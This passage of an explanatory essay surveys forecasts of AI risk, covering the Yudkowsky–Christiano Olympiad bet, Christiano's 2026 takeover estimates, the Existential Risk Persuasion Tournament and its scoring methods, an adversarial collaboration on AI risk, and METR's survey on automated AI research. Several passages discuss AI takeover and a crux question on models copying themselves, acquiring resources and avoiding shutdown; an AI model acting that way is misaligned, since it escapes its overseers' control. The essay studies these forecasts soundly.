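Christiano at first suggested that if Yudkowsky won, people who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of Christiano's. Doubling the weight treats each man's probability as if it followed from his theory of AI. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* objected that 1.05 times was more reasonable, which would raise an undecided observer's trust in Yudkowsky only from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared what each man had come up with after a few hours' thought.

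The history of Christiano's estimate supports the objection. If he had bet at his original 4%, the gold medal would have favoured Yudkowsky by 4 to 1, and the undecided observer would have become 80% confident in Yudkowsky's view. Christiano halved that ratio when he doubled his estimate after reading old exam papers, without learning anything new about AI.

In 2022 Christiano said that a gold medal for an AI might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and on what people chose to attempt than on steady increases in scale. He also gave reasons to discount such a result. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, so a jump there would not conflict with his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields, and there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with.

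The medal seems to be better evidence about how fast AI progresses than about whether progress comes gradually or in jumps. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought a conventional theorem prover might win in a lucky year, and that language models were very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. The models that won failed on the combinatorics problem but did far better overall than he had expected. Yet going from four problems to five in a year looks like rapid improvement rather than a sudden jump from nothing. Someone who expected rapid, continuous progress could have predicted the medal more confidently than either Yudkowsky or Christiano did. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, and Christiano said it made him uneasy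 that his position was the more unusual one.

### Where the two men stood in 2026

Christiano now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if developers do not slow down, according to *Paul Christiano*, an interview released on 16 November (Patel, 2026). He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers don't take precautions that would slow them down.

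In February 2022, Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040 and said that an Olympiad gold might raise this to 40%. He has since moved much further than that, so other evidence must have influenced him more than the medal did. His estimate of the danger has also changed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, he guessed that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, though he called this "kind of a random number". He now gives a similar figure for the chance of takeover within a single year.

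His account of how it would happen has changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano still expects AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI, with each improvement speeding up the next. There are signs that this has begun. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI is already greatly accelerating research at the leading companies. That favours Christiano's 2021 prediction that automation would build up gradually, but does not rule out a sudden jump later.

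Yudkowsky has kept his main conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In 2021 he also expected human-level AI to require at least one more big insight, and perhaps as many as four. He and Christiano never agreed on what would count as such an insight, so it is hard to say whether the methods behind the 2025 medals qualify.

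Christiano's shorter timeline makes the economic part of his theory harder to defend. World output has not been growing at anything like 19% a year, the rate that would double it in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon doubled output within a year, his prediction that a four-year doubling would come first would be wrong. The prediction could survive if even a superintelligence needed several years to build the factories and power plants for growth that fast. In 2021 Yudkowsky asked him what he would think if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that if the transformation were extreme enough to build structures around the sun by 2025, he would have been wrong.

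## The 2022 tournament that paid people to persuade each other

Yudkowsky and Christiano ran their own debate and agreed on only one bet. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more organised version of the same exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could win money for accuracy and for explanations that their teammates found useful. The institute's research director, the economist Ezra Karger, describes the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

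### Superforecasters and experts

About half of the participants were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In those tournaments, they had predicted things like the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold. These questions resolved soon enough to show who forecast well, but nobody had tested superforecasters on events decades away.

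The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute reverses these numbers, but it also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters. The experts included 32 on AI, 12 on nuclear war, 12 on biological risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run threats in general.

Neither group was a representative sample. The organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger recalled that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He also thought the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend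 about 50 hours forecasting them.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, compared their reasoning and revised their numbers. In the third stage the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and in the last stage each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, writing more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers paid the winners.

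The organisers spent about six months on definitions so that people who disagreed would be forecasting the same thing. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

### How to reward a forecast for 2100

Tournaments usually reward accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score encourages honesty because someone who believes the chance is 80% expects to average 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming certainty.

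Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, and few nearer events are good proxies for that risk. The organisers therefore rewarded forecasts for years up to 2030 based on outcomes, and used a method called reciprocal scoring for later years.

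In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing forecasters into two independent teams and rewarding each person for coming close to the other team's median. Suppose the five members of one team put the chance of some catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 20%, so their median is 4%. Each member of the other team gets a penalty equal to the square of their distance from that median in percentage points. Someone who said 5% gets a penalty of 1, and someone who said 10% gets a penalty of 36. The organisers can calculate these penalties as soon as the forecasts are in.

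This should encourage accuracy if forecasters expect each other to work hard. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three answers match, they can win with any of these numbers as long as they all pick the same one. But if they know one of them always does the modelling, the others can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

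This argument is weak because it assumes that everyone who studies the question carefully will reach the same answer. That is close to the common priors assumption in Aumann's theorem, and it fails for AI risk. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and expects the other team's median to be 0.5%, would get a penalty of about 90 for answering honestly and none for answering 0.5%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect each other to be biased. That is less convincing when one team is made up of superforecasters and the other of experts who think the superforecasters are badly wrong.

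Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other team has missed. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that people can look up, but they don't remove differences in judgement.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They found that people rewarded this way were as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the outcomes, and that both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. Nobody knows whether the same would hold for questions about 2100.

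The tournament avoided pressuring participants to hide their views by asking for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only their predictions of other people's answers counted towards the reciprocal score, so the reward for forecasts beyond 2030 didn't depend directly on what they believed.

The people who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. If people who are good at predicting forecasts also tend to be good at predicting events, these lower figures deserve extra weight. But only five AI experts were in that top fifth. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did better only at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a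 small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

### The forecasts for AI

The medians at the end of the tournament were:

| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

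The two groups were closer on how capable AI would become. The experts' median date for an "advanced AI" that met a long list of requirements was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about AI's effect on the economy. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

Like the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, superforecasters gave inconsistent answers. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, their median in a survey after the tournament was a 3.75% chance of 15% growth by 2070, which is higher than the chance they had given for the whole period to 2100. Not everyone answered the survey, which may explain some of the difference.

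Estimates of very low probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is asked. In the experiment described earlier, Karger and his co-organisers found that examples of rare events lowered the public's estimates of existential risk. The median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. The original 2% was between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. When the organisers later removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability left on the list, perhaps meaning only that the risk was very small. By 2024 the organisers had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts, who are probably less suggestible, so the size of the gap between those two groups is uncertain too.

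### What months of argument changed

Before participants had seen anyone else's forecasts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among the AI experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

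Only the experts had moved towards the other group's view. The superforecasters' median fell slightly, which took it further from the experts' original figure. Karger was unsure whether argument had caused the experts' change, because they may have been reacting to news about AI safety. He concluded that "persuasion was largely a wash".

People who applied Aumann's theorem would have changed their forecasts much more. Each group knew that the other included intelligent people who had spent months on the question, and each could read the other's reasons. A superforecaster who began at 0.5% and gave equal weight to the experts' 6% would have ended at about 3%, or at 1.7% using a geometric mean.

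### Why the two sides stayed apart

Karger thought the format might be partly to blame. The superforecasters and experts argued in writing on a website, with no set hours and nobody to help them find the source of a disagreement. Some participants later recalled being tired by the time the two groups met, after months of other work. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

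But weak engagement can't be the whole explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few minds changed even among the most active participants. The institute later brought together 22 people for a more intensive debate about AI, and they barely converged either.

Distrust of the other side's expertise was a more serious obstacle. Karger described exchanges in which an expert cited the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. The experts knew more about new technology, but people who choose to work on a danger may overrate it. The superforecasters had earned their record of accuracy on ordinary geopolitical questions. Participants on either side could therefore accept every fact the other offered and still think its judgement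 was poor.

The groups may also have relied on different base rates, or how often similar events happened in the past. For extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, both groups gave a median chance of about 0.004% by 2100. Scientists have evidence of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which left little room to disagree. Karger took the agreement as a sign that the experts didn't simply exaggerate every risk. For nuclear extinction, which has no such record, the experts' figure was about seven times the superforecasters'.

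People forecasting AI risk have to decide which past events count as similar. Participants who thought the risk was low pointed out that earlier forecasts of advanced AI had been wrong, and that killing people in remote places would be very hard. Those who thought it was high pointed to recent progress, the many ways an AI might cause a catastrophe, and the possibility that it would need to succeed only once. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. They may have started from a general sense that civilisation is fragile, which arguments about AI would do little to change.

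Disagreement about timelines explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants made forecasts on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. If AGI did exist by then, the AI experts' median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. Without that assumption, the experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 2% and the superforecasters' was 0.225%.

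The organisers later proposed another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This group also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

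That overestimate suggests they had misjudged how convincing others found their arguments. The other finding is weaker evidence of bias, because Yudkowsky and Christiano also made similar predictions for the next few years, and those predictions followed from their theories. Someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only in several decades would give an ordinary forecast for 2025 and an extreme one for 2100.

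Different starting assumptions and distrust of the other side seem the most convincing of these explanations. They reinforce each other, since people who think a claim is very unlikely tend to doubt the judgement of anyone who believes it.

### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025 some of the shorter-range questions had been resolved, and the two groups' accuracy on them might have given both a reason to trust one group more. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reported results for 38 of the 172 questions.

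Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, the subject of Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet. The groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

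| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column gives the likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. The four results are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all of them. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. Its real strength is somewhere between a single ratio of two to four and 65. It is evidence about who better understood the pace of AI progress, and only indirectly about who better understands the danger.

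The experts' advantage disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts made larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

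Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was about that of a participant at the 3rd percentile.

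However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules tend to predict well. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it was no better than extending the trend.

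### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The organisers had hoped to use participants' accuracy on 38 short-run questions to decide whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-run risks, including extinction, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

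The test had little chance of detecting a connection between short-run skill and long-run forecasts, because people with opposite views about risk had made similar short-run forecasts. It therefore doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for the long run. Karger compared the most worried third of participants with the least worried third and found that their median forecasts were far apart on hardly any near-term questions. As with Yudkowsky and Christiano, the two sides' forecasts were too similar for the outcomes to show which side was right. In the Rodriguez and Harris interview, a year before the results, Karger predicted that they would be "muddled" for this reason.

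Which group seems more trustworthy also depends on which questions are counted. The experts, who were more worried about AI, were more accurate on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38. The AI questions seem more relevant to AI risk, but there were few of them, and skill at predicting test scores may have little to do with judging whether people can control a more capable system. Karger did not expect the experts who best predicted spending on AI to hold any particular view about risk.

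Anyone who needs a number must therefore choose one with little help from the forecasters' track records. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, treated the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes, and found that his conclusions about the value of science depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. Karger suggests trying both sets of forecasts and being less confident in any decision that depends on which set is used.

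The disagreement doesn't affect every decision. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, perhaps because they thought work on AI was underfunded.

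### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Some are about AI's wider effects, including the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. These are closer to the main dispute than scores on reading tests, because the groups disagreed more about AI's effect on the economy than about its abilities.

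One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour, much stronger evidence than the Olympiad bet provided. If he doesn't, the ratio will be 99% ÷ 91%, or about 1.1 in the superforecasters' favour, which should hardly change anyone's mind. We will learn even less from the forecasts of extinction by 2030 if humanity survives, as both groups overwhelmingly expected, because the ratio will be only about 1.0002 in the superforecasters' favour.

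If AGI arrives early, the superforecasters will have been wrong about timing, and by their own conditional forecasts they should then become more worried. An early arrival would not show who was right about what happens next, because the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk. That comparison will be informative only if the worried and unworried forecasters disagreed more about 2030 than about 2025.

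## Studies that traced the disagreement to its source

The 2022 tournament showed how far superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about the risk from AI, but not why. In April and May 2023, its organisers brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views and asked them to find the reasons. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In such a collaboration, opponents work together, often with a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

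The project relied on conditional forecasts, in which people predict one event assuming that another has happened. Two later studies, one on the automation of AI research and one on the economy, also relied on them. If two people still disagree when both assume AI has reached a given level, their disagreement can't come only from different expectations about when it will get there.

### Eight weeks of discussion

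The organisers chose 11 "sceptics" from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give figures above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them.

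All 22 forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse so deep that, for at least a million years, the population stayed below 1 million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics read a set of essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. The organisers moderated about 35 of the calls, which lasted an hour each. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

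The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, mainly for reasons other than the discussions. Three of the six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason.

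Small changes of mind seem to be normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that they now knew when each side's theory held. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their minds enough. All the projects had finished or nearly finished, so the figures leave out people who gave up on working with their opponents.

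Those scholars had also designed studies together and seen the results. The participants in the AI project had only each other's arguments and the news, and most of the questions they chose as cruxes will not resolve until 2030. So their failure to converge is only weak evidence that they were stubborn.

### How to score a crux

Two people have a perfect crux when they disagree about the answer to a question but agree about what each answer would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice puts the chance of such growth at 1% and Bob puts it at 44%. Once they know whether the growth has happened, they will nearly agree about the risk of extinction.

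The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for real questions like this one. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on and four that they spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out what each person must believe about the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

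A question tells someone little if the answer is almost certain, or if neither answer would change their mind. The organisers combined these two considerations in a score called the value of information. If C is the event in the question, the score is:

*value of information = P(C) × D(if C happens) + P(not C) × D(if C does not happen)*

D measures how far the answer would move the person's probability of a catastrophe. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, then:

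*D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))*

D is zero when the probability doesn't change. It gives more weight to changes in small probabilities than a difference in percentage points does.

In another example, Alice gives a catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, she must lower her estimate to 15.7%, because her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must average 20%. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.00797 for the rise and 0.00267 for the fall, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

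To interpret that number, we can compare it with the most Alice could learn. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217 on the same scale, so her question scores about 2.1% of the maximum. This was typical of the better questions for the concerned group. The comparison also lets us score questions for sceptics, who have little to learn in absolute terms because they are already almost sure of the answer.

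Each group's best question was about whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030, which was worth 2.4% as much as an oracle to the median participant. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more, which was worth 1.2%. When each person could pick their own best question, the medians rose to 5.3% for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. Several questions on popular topics were worth nothing to the median participant in either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

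### The best crux for 2030

The organisers used a second score for how much a question would reduce disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairs of opponents, the pair in the middle of the ranking had the aliases Blake and Yael:

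| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of a catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging the odds that Blake and Yael gave to the finding produces a joint probability of about 22%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should reduce the 22.7-point gap by about 5%, or 1.2 points. They measured the 5% on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap. A plain average of the two possible gaps gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

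If testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected reduction in their disagreement comes from the more likely case, in which testers find nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

Other questions would probably push people further apart. Riley, a concerned participant, put the chance of a catastrophe at 30%, but would lower it to 15% if the named alignment researchers halved their own estimates and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, wouldn't change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so the question was expected to widen the disagreement between Riley and Claire by about 10%.

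The 1.2 points are a rough guide at best, because these scores depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and there are signs that they don't. One question described a scenario in which AIs had killed people in two separate events, with more deaths in the second. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in that scenario was 37% when they answered in about ten minutes, compared with their starting estimate of 25%. It was 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of the same question. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would not change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

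### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four reasons why the sceptics and the concerned group might disagree. One was that they misunderstood each other, as some critics of the tournament suspected. In a survey after the project, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists largely matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Sceptics knew that the concerned group considered alignment an unsolved problem and expected competition to make companies careless.

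However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Misunderstanding might explain part of the gap, but after weeks on the question, people who could repeat most of the opposing case still differed by a factor of more than 100.

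The groups also had different expectations about the next few years, which was another possible reason for their disagreement. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that testers would find the dangerous abilities by 2030, compared with 1% for the median sceptic. But if the testers did find them, the median sceptic would still put the chance of a catastrophe at only 1%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. No single question explained more than a small part of the disagreement. The organisers did not ask how participants would react to several surprising events together, though a combination might matter more than any one event.

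The groups differed more clearly in their longer-term expectations. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people and robots to improve more slowly than software, and they thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

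At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale, in each case because of AI. The median chances that one of them would happen were:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
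| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

For the period after 2100, the sceptics gave higher estimates than the concerned group. Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a bad outcome a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. (The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) This suggests that many sceptics thought AI could be disastrous, but not soon. One said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

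The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because adding milder outcomes to the list brings any two pessimists' estimates closer. For this century, the groups still put the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction at 12% and 0.02%. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, and a sceptic who is unsure about the distant future might give a 20% chance to almost anything that could happen in eight centuries.

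The last explanation was that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly once AI was much cleverer than they were. One concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplied the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. With five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the first method puts the probability of extinction at about 3% and the second puts it at about 97%.

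Rosenberg and colleagues inferred these differences from what participants wrote and did not test them separately. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that we would need to know whether concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects too, or only on AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports continuity. A third replied that theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against it.

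The evidence that the groups reason differently in general is therefore suggestive at best, while the evidence that they expected different things after 2030 comes from their own forecasts. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because someone who believes that the world changes slowly will expect AI to take centuries to displace people.

### METR's survey on the automation of AI research

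METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts again in a pilot survey in August 2025. METR wanted to know whether AI that could do AI research would greatly speed up progress, and what would happen to society if it did. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress.

The survey measured progress by "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to perform equally well, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as in the six years from the start of 2018.

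The experts' median estimate of the chance of such an acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked participants to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, which reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that seeing AI compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

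The superforecasters' estimate had moved, but the experts' had barely changed. That would make sense if the experts were already nearly sure that AI would reach this level, or if they thought that reaching it made little difference to the pace of progress. An expert who thought AI had an even chance of reaching it would, to be consistent, have to estimate 19.5% if it fell short and 20.5% if it succeeded, and so would learn almost nothing from the projects.

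The two groups disagreed again when METR asked them to imagine a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. The experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Neither group would learn much from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, because many participants already expected AI to do well on it by 2027.

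The two groups disagreed much more about what an acceleration would do to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. When asked to suppose a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which could not close the gap. If an estimate of 0.5% doubles to 1% and one of 18% doubles to 36%, the difference grows from 17.5 points to 35.

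However, METR's participants may have been imagining different futures. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and they expected that to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it had arrived. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI's effects may therefore have been about how capable AI would be after the acceleration. But the superforecasters also gave reasons that were clearly about effects, such as physical limits on how fast energy use can change and the likelihood that people would intervene.

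### Splitting up the variance in economic forecasts

In a larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) examined whether people disagree about AI's future effects on the economy because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect the same progress to have different results. They surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts between October 2025 and February 2026, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

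Participants estimated the probabilities of three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can finish years of research in months or days. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4%, and the rapid one 14.0%.

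The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2020s, and by 3.3% in the rapid scenario. For the late 2040s, the rapid scenario raised economists' median to only 3.5%, while the AI experts' median was 5.3%. Even 5.3% is far below the 30% that Barnett thought fully human-level AI would probably bring.

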